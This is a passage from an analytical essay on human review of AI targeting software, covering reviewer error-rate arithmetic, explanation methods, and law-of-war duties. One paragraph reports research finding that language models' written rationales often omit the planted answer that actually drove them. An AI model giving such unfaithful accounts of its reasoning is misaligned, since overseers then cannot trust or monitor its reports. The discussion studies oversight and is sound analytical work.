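The rubber-stamp argument, which holds that a trained officer's approval is bound to be meaningless, is weak as a claim about psychology. Military personnel do not automatically defer to a machine, and some prefer a human source or ignore the machine altogether. At West Point, most of the wrong advice did not change anyone's answer.

Critics of systems such as Lavender have mostly described organisational procedures. According to the Israeli officers, commanders wanted more targets and required little more than a check that the person was male. An officer who follows that procedure will approve nearly everything, whatever they think of the software. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue, about their own results, that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions, not the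 operator's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

The Israeli experiment and the Lavender testimony can both be accurate. A reader on Schneier on Security wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. The same person might also hesitate over a single strike in a survey but approve dozens a day at work.

A sceptical officer can reject many of a machine's recommendations without making the approved ones more accurate. Suppose that a machine recommends 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and that an officer who cannot tell which are wrong rejects 20. On average, the officer will reject 18 sound targets and two wrong ones. This avoids two mistaken strikes, but eight of the 80 approved targets are wrong, so the error rate is still 10%. To lower that rate, the officer needs information that separates the wrong recommendations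 from the sound ones.

Careful reviewers may also do little to limit the overall scale of an attack. Shereshevsky argues, from theory rather than from the experiments, that the more profound risk is the number of lawful targets software can find. The law of war permits forces to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to, and in the past they often held back only because they couldn't find and strike them all. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If officers rejected half of the system's targets, they would still approve more than 9,000 a year. Shereshevsky acknowledges that it is unclear whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software, or would simply attack as many targets as their staff could find.

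## What a human reviewer needs beyond a yes or no

A review is effective only if the reviewer rejects wrong yeses more often than right ones. A reviewer who sees only the system's verdict cannot do this, because every yes looks the same.

### Measuring a review by what it changes

The software in the earlier example flagged 585 people as fighters, and 90 of them were. If an analyst studies the file behind each yes, rejecting 80% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones, then 99 wrong yeses and 81 right ones remain. The share of yeses that are right rises from 15% to 45%. A second, equally skilled analyst whose mistakes are unrelated to the first analyst's would raise it to about 79%.

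| Review | Right yeses left | Wrong yeses left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Reviewer sees only the verdict and rejects 20% | 72 | 396 | 15% |
| One informed review | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Two independent informed reviews | 73 | 20 | 79% |

Suppose a reviewer rejects a share w of the system's wrong yeses and a share r of its right ones. The review then multiplies the ratio of right to wrong yeses by (1 − r)/(1 − w). The analyst in the example rejects 80% of the wrong yeses and 10% of the right ones, so this factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A reviewer who sees only the verdict can't tell right yeses from wrong ones, so however strict the reviewer is, w and r will be equal on average and the factor will be 1.

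Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by its results, specifically how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat the search for errors as a signal-detection task, in which people gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. This approach treats reviewers' ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones as separate from their readiness to object. Ordering officers to be more careful may only make them readier to object, so that they reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones.

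The second analyst in the example is useful only because the two analysts make different mistakes. If both rely on the same outdated database entry, the second may approve the same 99 wrong yeses as the first. The school in Minab reportedly passed more than one review in this way. Two reviewers may also each assume that the other is doing the real checking. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example and found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers.

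Review also takes time. At 20 seconds each, the pace one Israeli officer described for Lavender, 585 checks take 3.25 hours. At 30 minutes each, they take 292.5 hours, so a commander who wanted the results the same day would need about 37 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The second review, of the 180 remaining files, would add 90 hours. An armed force that bought the software to reduce staff might have to rehire many of them or generate fewer yeses.

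### What the reviewer needs to see

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four requirements for an effective overseer from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024). The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which exhaustion can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. A yes-or-no output from an opaque system provides almost none of the knowledge needed to recognise a risk.

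The reviewer first needs to know what a yes means. "This man commands a rocket unit" and "this man's phone called a rocket unit last week" require different checks, and the second could also be true of the commander's brother. If the screen shows only "target", two reviewers may apply different tests to the same person without realising it.

The reviewer then needs the source evidence, whether a picture, an intercepted call or a written report, and the date a sensor or person collected it. A recent date on a database entry may show only that someone renewed the entry. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out relevant passages and described how they supported the AI's verdict. Participants who saw these explanations followed wrong advice no more often than those who got no explanation, whereas broad summaries had misled people in earlier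 studies. The paper warns that cherry-picked evidence could still be very persuasive, so a reviewer should be able to open the whole source as well as the extract.

Calibrated confidence scores help a reviewer decide which yes answers deserve the most time. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite a 2024 experiment in which people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with a prediction alone. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the research on both confidence scores and training as inconsistent. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its errors on visual puzzles, the highest rate of any group, although the differences between groups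 were not statistically significant. On verbal logic questions, people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, slightly less than people who saw only the AI's answer.

A system that gathers only evidence supporting its "yes" gives the reviewer a one-sided file. The reviewer also needs evidence against that answer, such as the fact that the suspected launcher drives to a waterworks every morning. Naming an alternative may not be enough. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

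Reviewers also need to know where the system's developers tested it, which objects it tends to confuse, and whether current conditions resemble the tests. ARI wants Congress to require a model card, a standard document listing a system's tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses, before the Pentagon awards a contract. But a document in a procurement office won't help an analyst on shift, so someone would have to turn the limits it lists into warnings that appear when they apply. For example, if the system was never tested in snow, the analyst would see a warning when it snows.

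Finally, the reviewer needs a source that doesn't rely on the data behind the system's yes. A second classifier trained on the same pictures could easily make the same mistake. Human sources can also agree and be wrong, as in the 2009 firefight that Ramos describes. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the shot, the platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. If the intercepts had led the snipers to expect the enemy, the three reports were not fully independent. Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions but thinks that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

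### Time, training and authority to refuse

A reviewer with all this information still needs time to use it. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It presents this minimum as necessary for oversight but not sufficient. It cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little from extra time after about seven. Part of this research tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. Checking whether a man is a fighter takes much longer than taking in a road scene. At five seconds each, a reviewer could approve all 585 yeses in 49 minutes.

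Reviewers may use their time poorly if they divide it equally among all cases. Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses.

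Cohen and colleagues estimated how well such sorting could work on their visual puzzles. They applied a rule to answers they had already collected, accepting the AI's answer when its first choice was well ahead of its second and otherwise keeping the person's answer. Accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided every case themselves. However, the share of AI errors that people corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the rule accepted some confident mistakes. Fewer corrections may be acceptable in a puzzle if overall accuracy rises, but in targeting, the most confident mistakes could lead to strikes without anyone checking them.

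Reviewers need training in both the subject and the software. An analyst who can recognise a launcher may not know that the classifier mistakes cranes for launchers, while an engineer may know this but be unable to tell the two apart in a blurred picture. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help people interpret warning signs correctly, but targeting often provides little. After a strike destroys a house, nobody may find out whether the man inside was a fighter. If the unit records him as one anyway, its analysts may learn to trust a mistaken identification.

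The reviewer must also be able to refuse without penalty. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. An officer who has to prove the machine wrong before refusing has little real authority, since they may lack the information to do so. An officer who can't tell whether the machine is right should be able to stop or delay a strike that isn't urgent, and a refusal should count towards their workload just as an approval does.

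Some procedures aim to protect a reviewer's independence. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's explanation and justify any later change of mind. The evidence for such measures is mixed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such measures made people rely less on AI without making them better at deciding when to rely on it. If a reviewer hasn't seen the source evidence, their independent judgement is only a guess.

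### Explanations and the errors they reveal

Engineers have developed several ways to explain the output of an opaque system. An explanation may show a reviewer why the software produced a yes without showing whether the yes is correct, or the reverse. For example, an accurate report that the software reacted to a long tube doesn't establish that the tube launches missiles. An explanation that misstates how the software reached its answer may still lead the reviewer to a photograph that shows whether the answer is correct.

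**Feature highlighting** marks the parts of the input that most affected the score, often as a heatmap over the picture. One method covers each patch of the image in turn and records how much the score changes. Another, called SHAP, varies facts such as a car's age and mileage and estimates how much each contributed. These methods measure real effects on the output but only approximate how the model works, and Matschak and colleagues note that the results can be incomplete or misleading. If the heatmap highlights the ground instead of the truck, the reviewer has good reason to be suspicious. A heatmap that highlights the truck is less informative, because the model may have relied on the right part of the image and still given the wrong answer.

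*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that studies of whether highlighting helps users have produced mixed results. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, adding a heatmap to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. Its 27 participants got 37.0% of puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing a heatmap or a written explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though it did not improve their accuracy.

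Matschak and colleagues studied the causes of this misplaced trust. They asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was right half the time, and showed about half the participants a SHAP explanation. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome. Each of these two attitudes was associated with abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. After the researchers accounted for them, perceived transparency was associated with fewer such mistakes, but this benefit was smaller than the harmful effect through the two attitudes.

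That finding concerns how transparent the AI seemed, which the researchers did not assign at random. The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and adopting wrong advice was weak (0.105) and not statistically significant in a group of 200. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment with more than 1,500 people, reviewed in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Participants who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong.

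**Counterfactual explanations** describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if this vehicle were two metres shorter, the answer would be no". Engineers can verify such a statement by running the altered input through the model. This test confirms that the model's answer changes, but not that it should change there. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that gave a range of values instead of a single value in a price-estimation task. Participants who saw ranges understood the model better than those who saw single-value counterfactuals or feature scores. They also relied on the AI significantly more often than participants without explanations. Better understanding could justify some of that extra reliance, but it does not show that they caught more errors.

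Simpler readable models need no approximate explanation, because the rules people read are the ones that produce the output. A points system might add three points for launch tubes and two for a military convoy, and output yes when the total reaches five. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people predicted demand for bicycles with help from either a readable or an opaque model. The average error was 108.8 with the readable model and 115.9 with the opaque one, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger between people who could not change the model's prediction, whose average error was 128.3, and those who could use it freely, whose average error was 100.0.

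No short set of rules can identify a launcher from raw pixels, so some designs are only partly readable. A concept bottleneck model first uses a neural network to detect named features, such as tubes or tracks, and then derives its verdict from them. The user can correct a feature and see whether the verdict changes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people without specialist knowledge made more corrections when the model had misidentified features, which suggests that they noticed some of its errors. The network that detects "launch tube" is still as opaque as any other. This design would suit a reviewer who has the picture and can check each feature by eye. It would be less useful for a feature such as "behaves like a fighter".

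**Written rationales** from language models are the easiest explanations to read, but it is hard to know whether they are faithful, meaning that they report the real cause of an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted an answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rationales mentioned using the planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. The other rationales typically gave a different justification. Those models date from 2025, and results differ widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 models with publicly available weights, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, but a model can also keep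 producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. A language model that writes a rationale for a separate image classifier's yes may have no access to what caused that output.

A rationale can still help a reader check the answer. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the American law-school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI answered six of the ten correctly. The error column includes only cases where the person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

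| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the logic questions, the language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and the people who saw them were the only group to do better than the AI alone. On the visual puzzles, people who saw such explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although again the differences were not statistically significant. A plausible reason is that the text of a logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, while a fluent description of a picture is harder to verify.

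If analysts reviewing the 585 yeses did as well as the best group in the table, about 80 right and 260 wrong ones would remain, making 24% of them right. This may understate how well analysts would do, since some people who rejected the AI's wrong answer chose another wrong one and got no credit. Reviewing a target file is also very different from taking a law-school test. Even so, the 80% rejection rate in the example looks optimistic.

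Marusich and colleagues, a team that included a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Adding a language model's rationale to its prediction did not improve accuracy. Neutral rationales made people follow the prediction more often, and across the rationale groups, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Participants had only a short table of facts about each person, so they could not check whether a persuasive argument was true. An officer given a name, a score and a well-written paragraph would not be able to check the argument either.

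Zhu and colleagues propose a measure of whether a rationale helps readers judge an answer. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the rationale. The measure averages the raters' accuracy in each group after they read the rationale, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Because each group counts equally, a rater can't score well by trusting a model that is usually right.

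More accurate models generally scored lower on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Rewording rationales or adding expressions of confidence did not help. Scores improved only when the researchers added outside information, by comparing several attempts at a mathematics problem or by using an external fact-check. Other language models did most of the rating, but 19 students also took part, correctly judging 83.6% of mathematics answers without a rationale and 80.9% with one. These results suggest that a new image or an independent report would help a reviewer of targets more than a better-written rationale.

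### When there is no time to review

A crew facing an incoming missile has no time for a half-hour check, and a remote reviewer can't check the decisions of a weapon that has lost its radio link. In both cases, people can control the weapon only by deciding beforehand what it may do. Part of this is what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people watch how a system performs over many cases and retrain, redesign or restrict it before it causes more harm.

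Testing is the first part of human control over such a weapon, and showing that errors are rare takes many tests. If the weapon makes no wrong attacks in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

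Limits on place, time and target type reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it examines. On a road with 200 civilian vehicles an hour, it will make an average of one wrong attack every five hours. On a road with ten an hour and a limit of 30 minutes, the same software will make an average of 0.005 wrong attacks. Restricting the weapon to radars that are transmitting would exclude ordinary cars altogether, if it can reliably recognise the transmissions. These limits work only if commanders know roughly who will be in the area, and a column of refugees could invalidate that estimate within minutes.

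People also need to be able to deactivate the weapon and to understand what its controls do. ARI recounts that after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army put launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Before the second of that year's Patriot shootings, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The order triggered an automatic engagement, which the director either hadn't known would happen or had forgotten. Jamming can block a recall signal, so a weapon that may lose contact needs a time limit that works without a signal.

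Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that this kind of control is more than a fallback. In their view, the better-known idea of meaningful human control leads to micromanagement as machines become more autonomous. They would extend to machines the mission command approach that Western armed forces already use, in which commanders state their intent, set the constraints and acceptable risk, and let subordinates decide how to carry out the task. The comparison is weakest where mission command depends on a subordinate's understanding. A lieutenant who finds a wedding party where the orders predicted a convoy can infer that the commander wouldn't want an attack, but a classifier trained to find trucks can't. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

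### Oversight in name only

Some critics think requiring a human reviewer can do more harm than having no such rule. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to companies' misleading environmental claims. They draw on the researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green wrote that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. In targeting, a classifier that no commander would trust to fire by itself might become acceptable once an officer has to approve each strike, even if the officer catches almost none of its errors.

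Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone was better than the people. If this held for targeting, improving the software could make the human reviewer less useful.

One reply is that the survey sets a demanding standard by comparing the team with its better member. If the human is more accurate than the machine, the team can do worse than the human and still make fewer mistakes than the machine alone. Overall accuracy also treats a missed fighter and a dead civilian as equal errors, so a reviewer who stops many wrong strikes but also some sound ones could lower accuracy and still be worth having.

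Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism, including that poor oversight can create an illusion of control. They respond that people can design oversight properly, document who does what, and measure whether it works, while using other safeguards for risks that oversight can't address. This is a good answer for an armed force that does the measuring, but it doesn't help much when a supplier or ministry only points to a human in the loop.

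Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. An armed force could measure the effect by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, making them indistinguishable from real ones, and recording w and r. These cases would probably be easier than real ones, because someone has already established the truth, so the results would tend to overstate how well the reviewers perform. Until it has those figures, the force could require the software to be safe enough to use without a reviewer, and treat any errors the reviewers catch as a bonus.

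## Whether the law of war allows reliance on an unexplained output

An armed force needs to know whether it may lawfully fire on an unexplained yes, as well as how often its reviewers catch mistakes. The law of war has no rule written for opaque software, so the answer depends on what older rules require of the people who use it. According to Blanchard and Bruun, states broadly accept that commanders may use automated tools to help them meet their legal duties, and that there is a limit to this reliance. Where that limit lies is still in dispute.

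### The duties in the treaty

The main written rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action, attackers must presume that it isn't. This presumption doesn't cover objects with no normal civilian use, such as missile launchers.

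Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection and that the Protocol doesn't otherwise forbid attacking it. It also requires minimising civilian harm, refraining from disproportionate attacks and warning civilians when circumstances permit. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

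By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The treaty therefore doesn't bind the United States, which operates Maven, or Israel, which operates Gospel and Lavender. Both must still follow customary law, which consists of rules that states follow in practice because they consider them legally binding.

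Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers it likely that the duty to verify targets is customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding. Under a 2023 revision of its law-of-war manual, commanders are also to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as customary rules in a 2006 judgment on targeted killing. However, Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, report a dispute over whether states outside the Protocol must conduct formal weapons reviews.

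### The argument against relying on a bare yes

The argument that such reliance is unlawful runs as follows:

1. An attacker must have grounds for believing that the target is lawful.
2. A bare yes gives the attacker no grounds that they can assess.
3. An attacker who acts on a bare yes alone therefore breaches the duty to verify.

The need for grounds follows fairly directly from Article 57, since nobody can verify a target without learning something about it. How strong the grounds must be is much less clear. Wolf points out that a commander can only know with some probability that a target belongs to the enemy's forces, and the Protocol doesn't specify how high that probability must be. Almost no attack on a person would be lawful if the slightest doubt triggered Article 50, but if only serious doubt counts, someone has to decide whether a one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian is serious.

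The rules on doubt also work only if somebody notices the doubt. Article 52 names schools, but planners who trusted a database entry that coded the school in Minab as a military target may have felt no doubt. A yes-or-no output can have the same effect, because it doesn't show how close the score was to the cutoff. Kwik and Van Engers read the law as excusing reasonable mistakes made in good faith, provided that attackers considered all the information they should have. On that reading, a commander who could have asked for the score isn't excused because the screen showed only a yes or no.

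Some lawyers and analysts support the claim that a bare yes gives no grounds to assess. In *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Khyati Singh proposes a comprehension test. Operators need not understand the code, but they should know what inputs the system uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what it can't tell apart, such as a fighter with a rifle and a civilian with a shovel. Singh argues that an operator who can't say why the system recommended a target can't validate it.

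Wolf's analysis distinguishes facts that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxies, which only tend to accompany membership. Software can use either to classify a person. Press reports about Israeli targeting mention proxies such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. None of these makes anyone a lawful target. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten of a system's proxies has a 90% chance of being a fighter, and one who shows eight has a 70% chance. A further fact, such as being female, might reduce the chance to 0.1%. An operator who sees only "yes" doesn't know which proxies the person showed or whether the software considered any evidence against membership.

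However, a commander may have grounds from outside the output, such as a test report showing how often the system's yeses were right in similar conditions. Kwik and Van Engers think it unrealistic to expect commanders to analyse an algorithm in the field, and suggest that knowing how its outputs respond to its inputs would probably be enough. So even if a yes provides no assessable grounds by itself, a good test record may provide some.

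Whether acting on the yes alone breaches the duty then depends on what else was feasible. Lawyers usually define "feasible" as practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this as requiring attackers to take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose a slower version of the software would halve the share of yeses that are wrong. If two in ten are wrong, the slower version would remove 100 mistakes from every 1,000 proposed targets. If one in 100 is wrong, it would remove five. The delay could therefore be required at the higher error rate but not at the lower one, and a force that has never measured its error rate can't tell whether it has to accept the delay. Wolf therefore treats measuring that rate as a precaution in its own right.

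This reading gives armed forces considerable discretion, since they assess the military disadvantages themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) sets one limit on that discretion, which is that a force can't cite lack of time as an excuse if it deliberately shortened the time for checking targets. An officer with 20 seconds per name may be unable to check more thoroughly, but the commander who set that pace could have allowed more time.

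An attack may still be unlawful even when no further check is feasible. Staff who have done everything they can to check a target have met the duty to verify, but if they still don't know whether a man is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat him as one.

Wolf also argues that the duty applies well before an officer sees a yes, because an early mistake can undo careful work later. It applies when people choose which proxies to use and when they set the threshold. A lower threshold puts more civilians on the list, so setting it is a legal decision under Article 57 as well as a technical one, and some of the people responsible for it never approve a strike.

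### Informants, sensors and intuition

The most serious objection to the argument is that commanders have always relied on sources they can't inspect. Nobody can look inside the memory of an informant who says a house is a weapons store. Few officers could explain how a radar set turns echoes into a track. An experienced sniper may sense that a man on a roof is a lookout without being able to say why. The law doesn't prohibit the use of these sources. It also doesn't require perfect accuracy, which, as Kwik and Van Engers note, no weapon has ever had. If a good record is enough reason to trust an informant, a system that was right in 980 of 1,000 realistic tests seems to deserve at least as much trust.

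A stronger version of the objection is that a ban on using software's unexplained outputs could lead to more civilian deaths if the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should misclassify more civilians than people do.

One reply is that a track record justifies trust only in conditions similar to those in which it was established. The ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testers could not have foreseen. The radar classifier that Shaya tested lost most of its accuracy in new scenes. An informant can also become much less reliable in a new town, but will usually know that the town is new and may say so, while a classifier that returns only yes or no gives no such warning.

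Software errors are also more likely to be correlated. Suppose two informants each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly calling a particular house a weapons store. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only one in 100. Two copies of a classifier with the same error rate will always agree on the same picture, so the chance that both are wrong stays at one in ten. If 50 units use that classifier, all of them may misidentify the same kind of water tanker on the same day. The ICRC adds that an error in one function can cascade through the functions that depend on it.

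Finally, a commander can question a person, but not a system that outputs only yes or no. Asking "When did you see him?" or "Did you see the weapons yourself?" may reveal that an informant is repeating a rumour. Verification consists largely of asking such questions, even though people lie, misremember and invent reasons for their intuitions. This argument is weaker against a system that displays its source evidence, because an analyst can then question the evidence instead of the software.

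These replies suggest that tested reliability is adequate by itself only if the tests resemble the present conditions, no better check is feasible and little doubt remains. They don't show that every use of an opaque system is unlawful. The ICRC similarly considers that relying solely on the output of one decision-support system is "unlikely to satisfy" an attacker's obligation, and it wants users to be able to check the output against another source.

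Kwik and Van Engers go further and conclude that AI with no degree of interpretability is inconsistent with states' obligations. Their analysis deals mainly with physical weapons, not software that only advises. Their conclusion is also narrow, because they accept that understanding how inputs affect outputs is probably enough for a commander. A well-tested classifier with known weaknesses could meet that standard even if nobody could interpret its weights.

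### Reviewing a weapon that learns

Test results can serve as grounds for an attack only if someone produces them before the weapon reaches a unit, and an Article 36 review is the legal occasion to do so. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that its users can't direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal took that view of the M-87 Orkan rocket, as used against Zagreb, because it was too inaccurate to aim at particular targets in the city.

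A rocket's accuracy can be expressed as the typical distance by which it misses, but a classifier's accuracy varies with the scene it is analysing, so reviewers have to judge it for a particular setting. The same software could be acceptable for finding warships in open water but indiscriminate in a city full of delivery vans. Kwik and Van Engers cite the view that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably, but states have not agreed on what error rate would count as remote. Human Rights Watch is stricter, saying that compliance with the law is impossible when a system is fielded whose users don't sufficiently understand its behaviour.

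Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as allowing a classifier to look for launchers only in daylight, or in desert but not in towns. Kwik and Van Engers favour this approach because it turns the weaknesses that testers find into simple rules that a commander can follow. They contrast it with the Patriot shootings of 2003, when crews didn't know the system's weaknesses because developers had paid too little attention to finding them during design.

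The ICRC notes that developers can update decision-support software continuously while forces are using it, which makes earlier test results out of date. Article 36 covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon but does not specify how much an existing weapon must change to count as new. An armed force could freeze the software between reviews, at the risk of falling behind an enemy who changes tactics, or repeat a fixed set of tests after every update. Those tests would detect that the software could no longer recognise tanks, but might miss that it had started mistaking ambulances for tanks.

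It is also unclear whether a program that only recommends targets needs a review, since it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. But Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, and Wolf applies that term to classifying people by proxies. Wolf adds that if such a method produces false positives at an extremely high rate and the operators don't correct them, its use may amount to an indiscriminate attack. A state that exempted its recommendation software from review would have no legal review in which to discover this problem.

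### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Engineers can label examples and count mistakes in target identification because a truck either is a missile launcher or isn't, even if nobody learns which until later. Proportionality is harder to check because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and experienced commanders may disagree about the same strike. Training a classifier on strikes labelled "excessive" and "not excessive" would teach it the labellers' opinions.

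The answer also changes from one attack to the next. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a town offers a much greater advantage than destroying one without fuel. The expected harm depends on the bomb, the hour and who is nearby. Someone who approved a strike at midnight, when the street was empty, must reconsider it at eight in the morning, even though the launcher is the same and the classifier's yes is still correct.

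Software can still help with part of this judgement by estimating how many people are in a building or how far a blast will reach, probably better than a tired officer can. But even a good estimate can hide important differences. A building that certainly holds three civilians and one with a 10% chance of holding 30 both have an expected number of three. A commander might reasonably treat them differently, perhaps by waiting to see whether the second building is empty, but can't make that choice if the screen shows only "green".

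Armed forces already simplify this judgement with numbers. A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is a preset number of expected civilian deaths that typically determines how senior the approving officer must be. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill nine civilians falls below it whether the target is a general or a new recruit, though the strike might be proportionate against the general and grossly excessive against the recruit. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), warns that AI systems may worsen the problems with such values and reinforce an illusion of precision. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (Dorsey, 2025) similarly argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the judgement of context that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

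Numerical estimates have some advantages over unaided judgement, because officers have to state what they expect and investigators can compare that with what happened. This is a good reason to show a commander the estimate and its uncertainty, but it doesn't justify replacing the commander's decision with a system's yes-or-no output. The ICRC holds that people must make this legal determination themselves.

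### A missile at sea and a man in an apartment

Suppose a warship's radar detects an object 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second just above the waves. The ship's software labels it an anti-ship missile. The object will reach the ship in about 83 seconds, and the crew must launch an interceptor well before then.

Under Article 49, the Protocol's detailed rules cover sea and air warfare only where it may affect civilians on land, and otherwise leave the separate law of naval and air warfare unchanged. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Acting purely in defence doesn't exempt the crew, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence".

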